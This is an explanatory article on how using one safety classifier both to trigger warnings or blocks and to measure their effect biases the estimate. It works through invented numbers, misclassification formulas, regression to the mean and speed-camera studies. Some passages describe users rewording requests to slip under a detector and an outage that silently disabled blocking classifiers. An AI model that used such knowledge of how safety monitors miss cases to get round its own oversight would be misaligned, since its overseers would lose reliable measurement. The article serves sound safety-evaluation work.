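# Using the same classifier to trigger a safety intervention and to measure its effect

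## How one detector comes to do both jobs

Online platforms and AI companies use classifiers to find harmful material when there is too much for staff to read. Such a classifier, or detector, is a predictive model that scores how likely an item (a message, a conversation, a user account, a payment) is to be harmful. When the score passes a set value, the service takes an action, such as blocking the message, showing a warning or freezing the payment. Later, when someone asks whether the action worked, the detector's own flags are the most readily available data. If the company counts flags before and after introducing the action, and reports the drop as a drop in harm, it has used the same detector to select cases for treatment and to measure the result. This double use can bias the estimated effect, and in some arrangements no possible result could show that the action failed.

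*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety known as the Columbia Convening, calls safety classifiers a widespread practice in most chat applications. Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, says in *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) that classifiers help its staff decide when to steer an answer, stop it, warn a user or close an account. On Claude.ai, Anthropic runs a suicide and self-harm classifier, and when it flags a conversation, a banner with helplines appears. The team that runs Anthropic's classifiers also monitors how common particular harms are, though it has other tools for that, including one that groups conversations by topic.

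### One week at an imagined service

Suppose an AI service handles 1,000,000 conversations in a week and 1,000 of them are truly harmful, such as those in which the user gets help with fraud or malicious code. The prevalence, meaning the share of all conversations that are truly harmful, is 0.1%. This number is invented, but real estimates are of a similar size. *Who’s in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real conversations with AI models, found severe potential for disempowering the user in fewer than one in a thousand. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. These estimates cover different harms in different units, so they indicate only the order of magnitude.

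The service's misuse classifier gives each conversation a score between 0 and 1. The engineers choose a threshold, such as 0.9, and write a rule, called the trigger, that adds a warning to any conversation scoring above it. The warning is that the request appears to break the rules. An analyst then compiles a weekly safety report whose headline figure is the number of conversations that scored above 0.9. This count is a same-detector outcome, a measure of harm computed with the detector that triggers the intervention.

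Two rates describe how well the detector works at this threshold. Recall is the share of harmful conversations that the detector flags. If recall is 80%, the detector correctly flags 800 of the 1,000 harmful conversations. The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that the detector flags. If that rate is 0.05%, the detector wrongly flags about 500 of the 999,000 harmless conversations.

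| | Truly harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold (warned and counted) | 800 | 500 | 1,300 |
| Below the threshold (neither) | 200 | 998,500 | 998,700 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision, the share of flagged conversations that are truly harmful, is 800 out of 1,300, or about 62%. The detector wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in 2,000, but harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so even that low rate produces about 500 false flags. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. With a false positive rate of 1%, the imagined service would have about 10,000 false flags alongside its 800 correct ones, and precision would fall to 7%.

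The analyst sees only the right-hand column of the table. The service needs independent labels to split the 1,300 into 800 and 500, or to learn that the 200 exist. These labels are judgments of whether a conversation is harmful, made by people or systems that don't use the triggering detector's score and, as far as possible, don't share its errors.

### Three quantities behind one headline

A company that announces a 30% fall in harmful conversations could be referring to any of three quantities. The first is the flag rate, which was 0.13% in the imagined week. The second is the rate of truly harmful conversations, which was 0.10%. The third, which readers probably care about most, is harm in the world, meaning people defrauded or computers infected. The service has no figure for this third quantity.

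The flag rate can change even when users' behavior doesn't. Suppose the engineers raise the threshold, so that recall drops to 70% and the false positive rate to 0.02%. The detector now flags 700 harmful conversations and about 200 harmless ones, so the total falls from 1,300 to 900, a drop of 31%.

OpenAI released a new classifier for child sexual abuse images in November 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports the company's estimate that the classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than the existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. After a switch to the new classifier, weekly flags would fall by nearly half even if the amount of abuse stayed the same. A cautious blocking policy can raise the count instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that the company launched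 its model Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and accepted many false positives because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. A high block count under that policy mostly reflects how broadly Anthropic chose to block.

A correct flag doesn't always indicate harm, either. Anthropic's self-harm classifier flags fictional scenarios about suicide as well as signs of real suicidal thinking. This is a sensible design for triggering a banner with helplines, because an unnecessary banner does little harm. But the number of flags would be a poor measure of how many people are in danger.

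The gap between harmful conversations and harm in the world is even larger. A would-be fraudster may get a useless answer, or get a good one and never act on it. A blocked user may go to a competitor, so that prevalence falls on this service but the victim still loses the money. Platforms that host posts can measure harm somewhat more closely by counting how often people see violating content. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest defines prevalence as the share of views that went to violating content, since some posts get many views and others get none. A private conversation with an AI model has no such audience to count.

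### What it means for the warning to work

The causal effect of an intervention is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose the week above was the first with warnings, and there were 900 truly harmful conversations the week after. If there would have been 1,000 without the warnings, the warnings prevented 100. If there would have been 900 anyway because a wave of fraud was dying out, they prevented none. If there would have been 800, the warnings caused 100 more, perhaps by teaching some users which phrasings to avoid and encouraging them to try again.

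Nobody can observe what this week would have looked like without warnings. An analyst who compares this week with last week is using last week's figure as an estimate, and it may be a poor one. A holdout gives a better estimate. The service randomly picks, say, 130 of the 1,300 flagged conversations and shows them no warning. Because the choice is random, those 130 should differ from the other 1,170 only by chance, apart from the warning itself.

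Even with a holdout, evaluators must decide how to measure what happens next in the two groups. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a set of recommendations on testing models, a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. The soundness of a claim about a warning depends largely on how much the evaluation overlaps with the trigger.

### Degrees of sharing

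The overlap is greatest when the service uses the same model and threshold for both jobs. The 200 harmful conversations below 0.9 get no warning and are never counted. A user who rewords a request until it scores 0.85 also drops out of the count, which makes the weekly results look better. If the service instead blocks everything above 0.9 and reports how many conversations above 0.9 received an answer, the figure is zero every week, even if the detector flags conversations at random.

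A team can keep the same model but use a lower threshold for counting than for warning, such as 0.5 for counting and 0.9 for warning. The count then includes some of the missing 200 and still includes the user at 0.85, but it also includes more false flags. No threshold the team could use would catch the conversations that the model scores near zero, perhaps because they are in slang or in a language it handles badly.

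The team can instead measure the effect with a second model, but how much this helps depends on how that model was made. Developers can train a detector on human-labeled examples, or they can give a language model the written policy to reason from. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, which describes a model of the second kind, says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still perform better. With either method, the two models can share errors. If the labelers overlooked a certain kind of fraud, two models trained on their labels will both tend to overlook it, and two models that use the same policy will share its omissions.

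Agreement between models is easily mistaken for accuracy, as a figure from Anthropic shows. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude give a short safety assessment of each conversation right after responding. On Claude Fable 5, these assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful. The 78% measures agreement with that classifier rather than recall, because a harmful conversation that both models missed does not lower it. Such conversations are a practical concern, since self-assessment has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

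A safety intervention and the measurement of its effect can also share a definition of good behavior. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to sensitive conversations, which it calls taxonomies, and used them both to teach ChatGPT how to respond and to track how well it did. Using those taxonomies, it estimated that responses falling short of the desired behavior became 65% to 80% less frequent. If a taxonomy is wrong about what helps a person in crisis, the training and the score contain the same mistake. OpenAI also had clinicians rate responses, which is a different kind of check.

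Human review removes much of this dependence, but the result depends heavily on which items the reviewers get. If they read only the flagged conversations, they learn the classifier's precision (in the imagined week, 800 of the 1,300 are truly harmful) but nothing about the 200 harmful ones the classifier missed. Newsroom America reports that fal, an early user of OpenAI's image classifier, told the company that its reviewers had confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse material. That figure measures precision and doesn't show how much the classifier missed.

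Finding what a detector missed requires labeling a random sample of all items, flagged or not, and the misses can be most of the harm. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) audited the default moderation system of the social network Bluesky, which combines automation with human moderators and publishes its labels. The researchers read 1,000 posts that the system had labeled and agreed with 83.7% of the labels. They then read 1,000 random posts and found 4.5 times as many harmful ones as the system had, a recall of 22%. The researchers judged the posts themselves, so the recall figure depends on where they drew the line. Still, anyone who reviewed only the labeled posts would have thought the system worked well.

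A team can sample posts randomly and still use the detector's scores. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues use scores from the production safety models to set each post's chance of being sampled, then weight each post by the inverse of that chance, so a post with ten times the chance counts a tenth as much. They never use the scores as labels, so inaccurate scores make the estimate less precise but don't bias it toward the detector's classifications of what is harmful.

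### Why teams use one detector anyway

The main reason is that measuring the effect separately takes more work, especially when harmful conversations are rare. To find 100 of them by random sampling, reviewers at the imagined service would have to read about 100,000 conversations. At a minute each, that is some 1,700 hours, or 42 working weeks for one person. Reviewing all 1,300 flags takes 22 hours, and counting them takes no reviewer time because the classifier has already scored the conversations. Companies also lack the computing power to run a second check on everything. Anthropic says its classifiers must process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, while keeping the extra computation small. User reports take little work to collect, but they miss some cases. Dobi and colleagues point out that some people do not report content they went looking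 for, and the same presumably holds for a user who asked a chatbot for malware.

The cost argument has weakened, though. Dobi and colleagues report that having a language model label the sample, with checks against human judgments, cuts costs more than tenfold and gives results about 15 times sooner. But a language model also produces false positives, and at a prevalence of 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% means that about half of its positive labels are wrong.

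Speed matters to a team that wants to know within days whether a change had any effect. On Bluesky, Singh and colleagues found a median delay of 7.1 seconds for the label "porn" and 8.4 days for "rude", and they read the long delays as a sign of human involvement.

A detector is also more consistent than human reviewers. A frozen detector gives the same conversation the same score months later, while the clinicians whom OpenAI asked to judge responses agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. This advantage lasts only while the model and threshold stay fixed, and safety teams have good reason to keep improving both. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones.

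Engineering habit is probably another reason, since the code that acts on a flag is the natural place to record it. Constantin (2026), for example, reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, some 133 million exchanges. One internal setting had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic, so a count of logged flags would have shown no problem on those platforms for eleven months. Anthropic had to run a different model over the transcripts to find out what had happened. Of the 1,197 transcripts that model flagged as high risk, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful output.

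### Two faults with different cures

Using one detector for both jobs creates two problems, and a team can fix either one without fixing the other. The first is selection. The detector determines who gets the warning, so warned conversations differ from unwarned ones before the warning appears. Users picked for an unusually high score will also tend to score lower next time, even without a warning. A randomized comparison, such as the holdout of 130, fixes this.

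The second fault is that the detector also supplies the outcome, so its misses and false flags carry over into the measured effect. They distort it most when the warning changes how people write. Suppose the service runs its holdout perfectly and then scores both groups with the misuse detector. If warned users have learned to phrase the same requests more blandly, the warned group will show fewer flags than the holdout with no less harm. To detect this, the service needs labels that the detector did not produce.

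## How detector errors become errors in the measured effect

How much a detector's misses and false flags distort a measured effect depends mainly on whether it errs equally often in the treated and untreated groups.

Suppose the imagined service randomly splits its users into two groups, each with 1,000,000 conversations a week, and shows warnings to only one group. The analyst runs the misuse detector on every conversation and compares the number flagged in each group. Because the split is random, selection does not bias the result.

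### Constant errors make the effect look smaller

One equation connects the flags to the harm:

measured rate = recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

The first term covers the harmful conversations that the detector flags, and the second covers the harmless ones it flags by mistake. The group without warnings matches the imagined week, so the two terms are 800 and 500 per million, for a total of 1,300 flags. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), a statistics paper on using language models as graders, calls this equation the classical misclassification relationship. The standard method for solving it for the true rate comes from a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen on screening tests.

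If recall and the false positive rate are the same in both groups, part of the error cancels when the analyst subtracts one measured rate from the other. What remains is:

measured difference = (recall − false positive rate) × true difference

*Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on safety models in drug discovery, derives the same result. Statisticians call the factor in parentheses Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless items equally often. For the imagined detector it is about 0.8, so if the warnings cut harmful conversations from 1,000 to 625, flags fall by 300 instead of 375.

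The percentage shrinks further, from 37.5% (375 of 1,000) to 23% (300 of 1,300), because the 500 false flags are counted both before and after the intervention. When false positives are rare, the measured percentage is roughly the true percentage times the detector's precision before the intervention, here 37.5% × 62%. With a false positive rate of 1% and a precision of 7%, the same warnings would appear to cut harm by less than 3%.

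*Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias* (Ii, Hiro and Nakazuru, 2022) gives a formula for the measured risk ratio in medical database studies, and the formula reproduces the 23%. The distortion depends on how common the outcome is and on recall divided by the false positive rate, and it is much greater when the outcome is rare. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* describes a hypothetical trial in which 80% of treated patients and 40% of controls respond, a ratio of 2. A measure with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate would give a ratio of 1.74. If the true rates were 0.2% and 0.1%, the true ratio would still be 2, but the same measure would give 1.007.

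Low recall distorts a relative effect much less, as long as recall is equally low in both groups. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* used simulations and found almost no bias in the relative effect when tests missed the same share of infections in both groups and produced no false positives. With a false positive rate of 1%, the vaccine always looked less effective than it was.

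False flags also keep the flag count from falling to zero, so warnings that ended all harm at the imagined service would reduce flags by only 62%. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found a similar problem in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, where they reduced toxic output from a language model and scored the results with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. After the strongest interventions, human raters disagreed with most of the high toxicity scores that remained. Of the outputs scoring above 0.5 from a model trained on heavily filtered text, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Toxicity had fallen by the human ratings too, so the interventions worked, but it was unclear whether lowering the scores further would have made the text any less toxic.

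Using the same detector to trigger an intervention and to measure its effect can understate the effect as well as exaggerate it. It understates the effect when the detector's error rates are constant, so a company that reports a 23% fall may have achieved a 37.5% fall.

However, *Beyond survivorship bias* points out that understating an effect makes a test too lenient when the aim is to rule out an increase. Suppose the service wants to replace its warning with a shorter one, provided that this adds no more than 300 harmful conversations per million. If the true increase is 350, the detector measures about 280, so the shorter warning passes the test.

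### Errors that the intervention changes

Constant error rates are a strong assumption, because the warning may change the text that the detector scores. Epidemiologists call it differential misclassification when error rates differ between treated and untreated cases, or between before and after. Users can lower recall by disguising their wording, but recall can also fall if nobody does. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 harmful conversations contain blunt requests, all of which the detector flags, and 400 contain careful ones, of which it flags half. If the warning deters half the blunt users and none of the careful ones, 700 harmful conversations remain and the detector flags 500 of them. Recall drops from 80% to 71%, so correct flags fall by 37.5% even though harmful conversations fall by only 30%.

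Blocking can have a similar effect by cutting conversations short, which leaves the detector less text to score. The false positive rate can also change. A student who gets an unjustified warning may start adding explanations to innocent questions, which could raise or lower the score.

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes the general problem that a decision can affect both the outcome people care about and the proxy that stands in for it. For example, a treatment program can raise patients' medical costs while improving their health. Anyone who used costs as a measure of illness would conclude that the program had made patients sicker.

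The size of the bias follows from a short calculation. Score each conversation 1 if it is truly harmful and 0 if not, and do the same for whether the detector flags it. Let δ be the average of truth minus prediction in a group. Each miss adds one and each false flag subtracts one, so for the group without warnings δ is 200 − 500, or −300 per million. The measured rate in any group is the true rate minus δ. Writing δ0 for the control group and δ1 for the treated group:

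measured effect = (true rate 1 − δ1) − (true rate 0 − δ0) = true effect + (δ0 − δ1)

The bias is therefore δ0 − δ1. Mozer (2026) derives this expression in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* for randomized experiments in which a model scores written text. In one of Mozer's examples, a writing course leads students to write more structured essays, which a language model may score more reliably than essays by students who didn't take the course.

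If the detector's error rates are constant and the intervention has no true effect, δ0 equals δ1 and the bias is zero. Constant error rates can make a real effect look smaller, but they can produce a false effect only by chance. If the intervention changes the error rates, the measurement can understate a real effect, reverse its direction, or show an effect where there is none.

A larger sample doesn't reduce the bias, because δ0 and δ1 are averages and the number of conversations doesn't appear in the formula. The European Food Safety Authority explains in its *Draft for internal testing Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence* that random error shrinks as a study grows, while systematic error would remain even in an infinitely large study. Human labels don't remove the bias either if the analyst pools them to make a single correction for both groups, because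 that correction cancels in the subtraction.

The size of the bias depends on how much the error rates differ between the groups. In the vaccine simulations, recall of 97.5% among the vaccinated and 92.5% among the unvaccinated inflated the odds ratio by a median of 9%, which makes the vaccine look worse. Swapping the two recalls deflated the odds ratio by 4%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger distortion in real data. Mistral Large judged two other language models' answers to exam-style biology questions. The arithmetic is the same, except that the judge looks for correct answers instead of harmful ones. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw judgments put it 12.7 points behind (95% interval 7.9 to 17.3). The judge's recall minus its false positive rate was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only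 0.09 on Gemma's.

*Misclassification in Difference-in-Differences Models* (Denteh and Kédagni, 2022) covers a related problem, in which the errors concern who received the treatment. It shows that arbitrary errors can reverse the sign of the estimated effect, although under certain conditions errors unrelated to the outcome only shrink it. Researchers facing that problem therefore can't safely assume that measurement error only makes their estimates too small.

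### Three worlds behind the same report

Suppose the detector flags 1,300 conversations in the group without warnings and 1,000 in the group with them. The service reports that warnings reduced flagged conversations by 23%. At least three different situations could produce that result, even if the false positive rate stays constant.

| With warnings | Harmful conversations | Recall | Correct flags | False flags | Total flags | True effect | Bias |
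|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm unchanged | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 0 | −300 |
| Harm down | 625 | 80% | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | −375 | +75 |
| Harm up | 1,250 | 40% | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | +250 | −550 |

In every row, the true effect and the bias add up to −300, and the analyst sees only this total. In the first row, the warnings did not change the number of harmful conversations and only made them harder to detect. In the second, the warnings reduced harmful conversations by more than the measured effect. In the third, they increased harmful conversations, perhaps because users who learned to get past the detector then tried more often.

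A significance test can't show which of these three worlds is the real one. If conversations are independent, the 95% interval for the fall in flags is about 206 to 394 per million in all three, well above zero. That interval happens to contain the true fall in the second world, which is 375. With a hundred times as many conversations, it narrows to between 291 and 309 and excludes the true fall in all three worlds.

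Because the split was random, the warnings caused roughly 300 fewer conversations per million to score above 0.9. If the false positive rate stayed the same, correct flags fell from 800 to 500. Recall times the number of harmful conversations must then equal 500, which could mean 500 conversations at 100% recall, 700 at 71% (as in the example with blunt and careful users), or 5,000 at 10%. So there were at least 500 harmful conversations, but the flags alone set no useful upper limit. If the false positive rate may also have changed, the lower limit of 500 no longer holds, because all 1,000 flags could be false.

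A drop in recall can hide a rise in harm even if recall doesn't halve. If recall fell from 80% to 64%, a 25% rise in harm would leave the flag count unchanged. A reader could reasonably doubt that a warning would halve recall, but that doubt relies on outside knowledge about users and detectors.

### When the answer is zero by construction

A biased count still carries some information about the true rate, but some setups produce a count that carries none. For example, if a system blocks every conversation that scores above 0.9 and then reports how many above 0.9 got through, the count is zero every week. Among the conversations that get through, the detector's recall and false positive rate at that threshold are both zero, so the equation gives a measured rate of zero at any prevalence. The true rate can't be recovered from it, because solving the equation for the true rate means dividing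 zero by zero.

The blocking may well have done good. In the imagined week it would stop 800 harmful conversations, while a detector that picked 1,300 conversations at random would stop only one or two. The figure is zero in both cases, so it is useful only as a check that the block is running. It could reveal an outage like the eleven-month one on Anthropic's feedback platforms, if the scores are still available when the blocking fails.

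In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent's automatic quality gate failed none of 100 test conversations, although a human reviewer confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The gate reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks, and wasn't connected to the quality scores that a language model was also producing. Nothing had blocked the bad conversations. No statistical correction can recover a true rate from such a zero, and someone who sees only the figure can't tell whether it comes from blocking, a missing connection or an absence of problems.

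Using a lower threshold for counting only partly solves this. Suppose 3,000 conversations score above 0.5, including the 1,300 above 0.9. Blocking the 1,300 cuts the count of delivered conversations above 0.5 by 43%, whether or not any of them were harmful. The analyst could learn about the intervention's effect only from changes among the other 1,700.

The same thing happens at the top of a scale. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, reordered the output of 60 search systems with Umbrela, a tool that uses a language model to judge a document's relevance to a query. They then scored the new rankings twice, using Umbrela's judgments and those of human assessors. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 by Umbrela's judgments but only 0.68 to 0.72 by the human ones. The reordering had improved the rankings by human standards, but they were much further from perfect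 than Umbrela's scores indicated. Umbrela's scores also became less reliable for comparing systems. Umbrela and the human assessors disagreed about which of two systems was better in about 8% of pairs before the reordering and 18% after it.

In one experiment, Welbl and colleagues used a filter that generated up to four continuations of a text and stopped at the first that a toxicity classifier scored below 0.01. They chose a classifier other than Perspective API for the filter because they were going to use Perspective API to score the results.

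### Reading every result as success

A biased count of flags can still test the claim that warnings reduce harm, as long as some possible count would be evidence against it. For example, if the detector's errors were constant and flags rose from 1,300 to 1,500, the rise would be evidence against the claim. There are two situations in which the count can no longer test the claim.

One error is a result that is zero by construction. Because it would be zero whether or not harm fell, it is not evidence about whether harm fell.

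Errors also arise from how people interpret changes in the number of flags. When flags fall, the safety team credits deterrence. When they rise, it credits better detection. When they stay level, it can say that the safeguards are keeping pace with a growing threat. Each explanation could be true, since the measured rate depends on both prevalence and recall, but the team is choosing the explanation after seeing the number. If it would have declared success at 1,000, 1,300 or 1,700 flags, it has learned nothing about harm from the count.

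The remedy is to decide in advance which result would count as failure, and to require separate evidence for any claim of better detection. Suppose flags rise from 1,300 to 1,700 and the team says its detector has improved. If labeled samples show that recall rose from 80% to 90% and the false positive rate held steady, the improvement would add 100 flags if the number of harmful conversations had not changed. The other 300 are evidence of more harmful conversations.

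Checking some results more closely than others is a milder version of the same habit. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues treat unusual rises in measured prevalence as suspect until they are checked, because false positives tend to push the figure up when harms are rare. They relabel the same posts and send the positives that most affect the figure to policy experts. This check can confirm a rise as well as dismiss it, so the measure remains falsifiable. But rereading positives can't uncover missed violations, so it wouldn't reveal that a fall was caused by declining recall. The team also sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers, who can find both false positives and missed violations.

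### A new model or threshold between periods

A comparison of one month with the next is open to a further problem, because engineers may have changed the detector in between. If harm stays the same, the measured rate changes by:

prevalence × change in recall + (1 − prevalence) × change in false positive rate

When harm is rare, even a tiny change in the false positive rate has a large effect on the number of flags. If harm occurs in 0.1% of cases, improving the false positive rate from 0.05% to 0.03% removes 200 flags per million cases, or about 15% of the total. A serious loss of recall, from 80% to 60%, would reduce the count by the same amount.

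In a randomized comparison, the analyst can score both groups with the same version of the classifier, so a new release needn't create a difference between them. In a comparison over time, the analyst can rescore the earlier conversations with the new version. Dobi and colleagues do something close to this when they update the model that guides their sampling. They run the old and new versions side by side and check that the prevalence estimates agree within statistical error. They also record the model and prompt versions behind every label, and relabel older content from time to time as policies change.

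This requires knowing that the detector changed. Both Mozer and Dietz et al. warn that companies offering language models may update them without notice, so a team that uses one of these models as its detector could be switched to a new version halfway through an evaluation.

Recall can differ between periods even when the same version of the classifier scores every conversation. If users have changed how they write, that version may catch 80% of harmful conversations from March and 50% of those from April. Retraining it on April's conversations could reverse the bias by making recall higher for April than for March.

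### When a same-detector outcome is sound

A same-detector outcome can support a claim about harm if three conditions hold. The trigger must not determine the outcome, so the analyst should count what users in both groups do after the intervention and exclude the items that the trigger removed. Both groups need the same model version and threshold. Recall must also be well above the false positive rate. If the gap between them is only 0.09, as it was for Fiedler's judge on Gemma's biology answers, a true difference of five percentage points would appear as less than half a point.

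The hardest condition to meet is that recall and the false positive rate are the same in both groups. This is more plausible when the intervention gives people no reason to change what they write and doesn't drive away the easily detected cases more than the others. The service still needs to check it with labeled conversations from each group. Fiedler recommends reporting recall minus the false positive rate for each side of a comparison, along with the difference between them and its uncertainty. Finding no clear difference doesn't prove that the condition holds. On math questions, Fiedler could not statistically distinguish the judge's quality on the two models' answers. The models were practically tied, yet one was 4.6 points behind in the raw judgments, with an interval that excluded zero.

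As another check, Mozer suggests measuring an outcome that the intervention should not affect. The imagined service could have reviewers pick out plainly harmless conversations in each group, such as requests for recipes. If the detector flags a larger share of these in one group than in the other, its false positive rate has shifted, though this check does not measure recall.

If all the conditions hold and the comparison is fair, the flags show whether the intervention had an effect and in which direction. They also give a conservative estimate of the percentage by which harm fell. Calculating the true size of the effect requires estimates of both error rates. A test meant to rule out an increase in harm needs a stricter limit when it counts flags. If recall exceeds the false positive rate by 0.8, a tolerance of 300 extra harmful conversations becomes 240 extra flags.

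A claim about the number of flags requires far fewer assumptions. If every flag goes to human reviewers and the service wants to know whether warnings shortened their queue, a fall from 1,300 flags to 1,000 is a 23% reduction in all three scenarios.

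## How selection by the detector distorts the comparison

So far, the imagined service has split its users at random before warning any of them. Most services instead warn everyone who scores above the threshold, then compare those users with their own earlier behavior or with users who got no warning. Either way, the detector has selected the warned users, so the two sides of the comparison would differ even if the warning did nothing.

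### Regression to the mean

Suppose the service gives each user a weekly score, measured in standard deviations from the average user. It warns the top 6% or so, whose scores average 2. The correlation between one week's scores and the next week's is 0.6, where 1 would mean that users keep exactly the same positions and 0 that the two weeks are unrelated. If the warning has no effect, the group's expected average for the following week is:

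expected next score = correlation × first score = 0.6 × 2 = 1.2

The warned users' average score falls by 40% even if the warning has no effect, and the number of them flagged falls by more. If the scores follow a bell curve, the threshold that picks this group is about 1.6, and only about a third of the group would pass it again the next week. The service could truthfully report that two thirds of warned users were not flagged again, but the figure would be the same if it had never shown the warnings.

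Statisticians call this regression to the mean. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* traces the idea to Francis Galton, who noticed that the children of tall or short parents tend to be closer to average height than their parents are. More extreme first scores are expected to change more, so a strict threshold produces a larger false improvement than a loose one.

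Comparing warned users with unwarned ones gives the opposite error. In the second week, the warned group still averages 1.2 while the unwarned group averages slightly below 0, so the warnings appear to have made people worse.

The total number of flagged users doesn't regress in this way, because other users rise above the threshold as those flagged earlier drop below it. But if the company introduced warnings in response to an unusually bad week, the total will probably fall afterward too, since the company picked that week for being extreme.

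Scores fall back for two reasons, which need different remedies. The first is measurement error. *A tutorial on the use of exploratory efficacy outcomes* describes a hypothetical trial of 50 patients whose quality of life never changes, so their scores change only because of this error. The second is real fluctuation in the person. *Combined bias suppression in single-arm therapy studies* describes patients who seek treatment when their symptoms peak and then return to their usual state. Similarly, a user who asks one week how to get revenge on a former employer may have calmed down by the next.

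To see how much each remedy achieves, suppose that lasting differences between users account for 60% of the variance in scores, real weekly fluctuation for 25% and detector noise for 15%. If the warned group's average score is 2, lasting differences contribute 1.2 of it, an unusually bad week 0.5 and noise 0.3. An independent measure of the same users would not share the noise that got them selected, so it would fall from 1.7 in the first week to 1.2 in the second. That removes 0.3 of the 0.8 false improvement and leaves 0.5, because these users did behave worse in the week the detector picked them. Comparison with an untreated group picked by the same threshold removes the full 0.8, since that group's average would also fall from 2 to 1.2. It doesn't remove detector errors that the warning itself changes, because those are a fault in the scoring.

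Some detector errors don't regress to the mean. If the detector misreads a crime novelist's drafts every week, the novelist's score stays high, and the error counts among the lasting differences.

### What happened at speed camera sites

Road safety researchers have measured regression to the mean in a similar setting, where a threshold triggers an intervention on roads instead of users. British authorities put speed cameras on stretches of road with many recent accidents. *Costing lives or saving lives* (Mountain, Hirst and Maher, 2004) cites guidelines that required 8 injury accidents per kilometer over the previous three years, at least 4 of them fatal or serious.

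They studied 62 fixed cameras on roads with a 30 mph limit and divided the change in accidents within 500 meters into its causes.

| | All injury accidents | Fatal and serious accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Observed change | −26% | −34% |
| Regression to the mean | −5 points | −18 points |
| National trend | +4 points | −5 points |
| Effect of the cameras | −25 points | −11 points |

For fatal and serious accidents, regression to the mean accounted for more than half of the fall. The remaining fall of 11 percentage points, attributed to the cameras, had a 95% interval from a 26% reduction to a 9% increase, so it could be due to chance. The accidents had been counted correctly, but the high counts before each camera was installed were partly bad luck, so more accurate records would not have solved the problem.

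Mountain and colleagues estimated what would have happened without cameras using empirical Bayes, which takes a weighted average of the accidents recorded at a site and the number a statistical model predicts for similar roads with similar traffic. With their formula for one common type of road, if a site had 12 accidents in three years and the model predicts 5, the estimate for the next three years is about 10. The smaller the predicted number, the more weight the prediction gets, because chance plays a larger part in small counts. That helps explain why fatal and serious accidents, which were about a sixth as common as all injury accidents, regressed so much more. Harmful conversations per user are usually even rarer, so they should regress strongly too.

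The same mechanism can make an intervention look harmful. Newspapers named the "worst" camera sites, meaning those where serious accidents rose after installation. Mountain and colleagues point out that such a rise could occur because there were unusually few accidents beforehand.

The size of the correction varies a lot. *The Effectiveness of Speed Cameras* (Allsop, 2010) reviewed the national camera program, which covered more than 4,000 sites. Authorities had often picked sites using data from years that overlapped with the evaluation's baseline, so the baseline tended to be too high. Researchers could correct for this at only 216 urban sites. The correction reduced the estimated fall in fatal and serious collisions from 38.9% to 23.5% at fixed cameras and from 51.6% to 17.6% at mobile cameras.

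Few sites had the data needed to correct for regression to the mean, and the model did not suit rural roads. Allsop quotes an analyst who would gladly make the correction if someone could supply "an appropriate mean". An AI company would face the same difficulty, since it would need a model of how users similar to those it warned behave without a warning.

Allsop also checked the recorded falls in casualties against changes in traffic speed. Given how casualties usually vary with speed, the slower traffic at mobile urban sites should have cut deaths and serious injuries by about 10%, but the recorded fall was 35%. At fixed urban sites the two figures were much closer, at 41% and 47%. An evaluator of warnings could similarly check whether the behavior the warning is supposed to change has changed enough to explain the result.

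Regression to the mean had inflated the estimate of the cameras' effect, but Allsop still concluded that they prevented about 3,600 injury collisions in the year to March 2004.

Later estimates still depended on assumptions about how authorities had picked the sites. In TransportXtra's *DfT endorses new method to measure speed camera impacts*, Allsop revised an estimate for nine areas from 27% to 22% after changing the assumed selection years. Transport Scotland acknowledged that the annual comparisons it had published since 2010 for more than 400 camera sites made no allowance for trend or regression to the mean, although both the problem and its remedy were well known by then.

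### Outcomes that nobody gets to see

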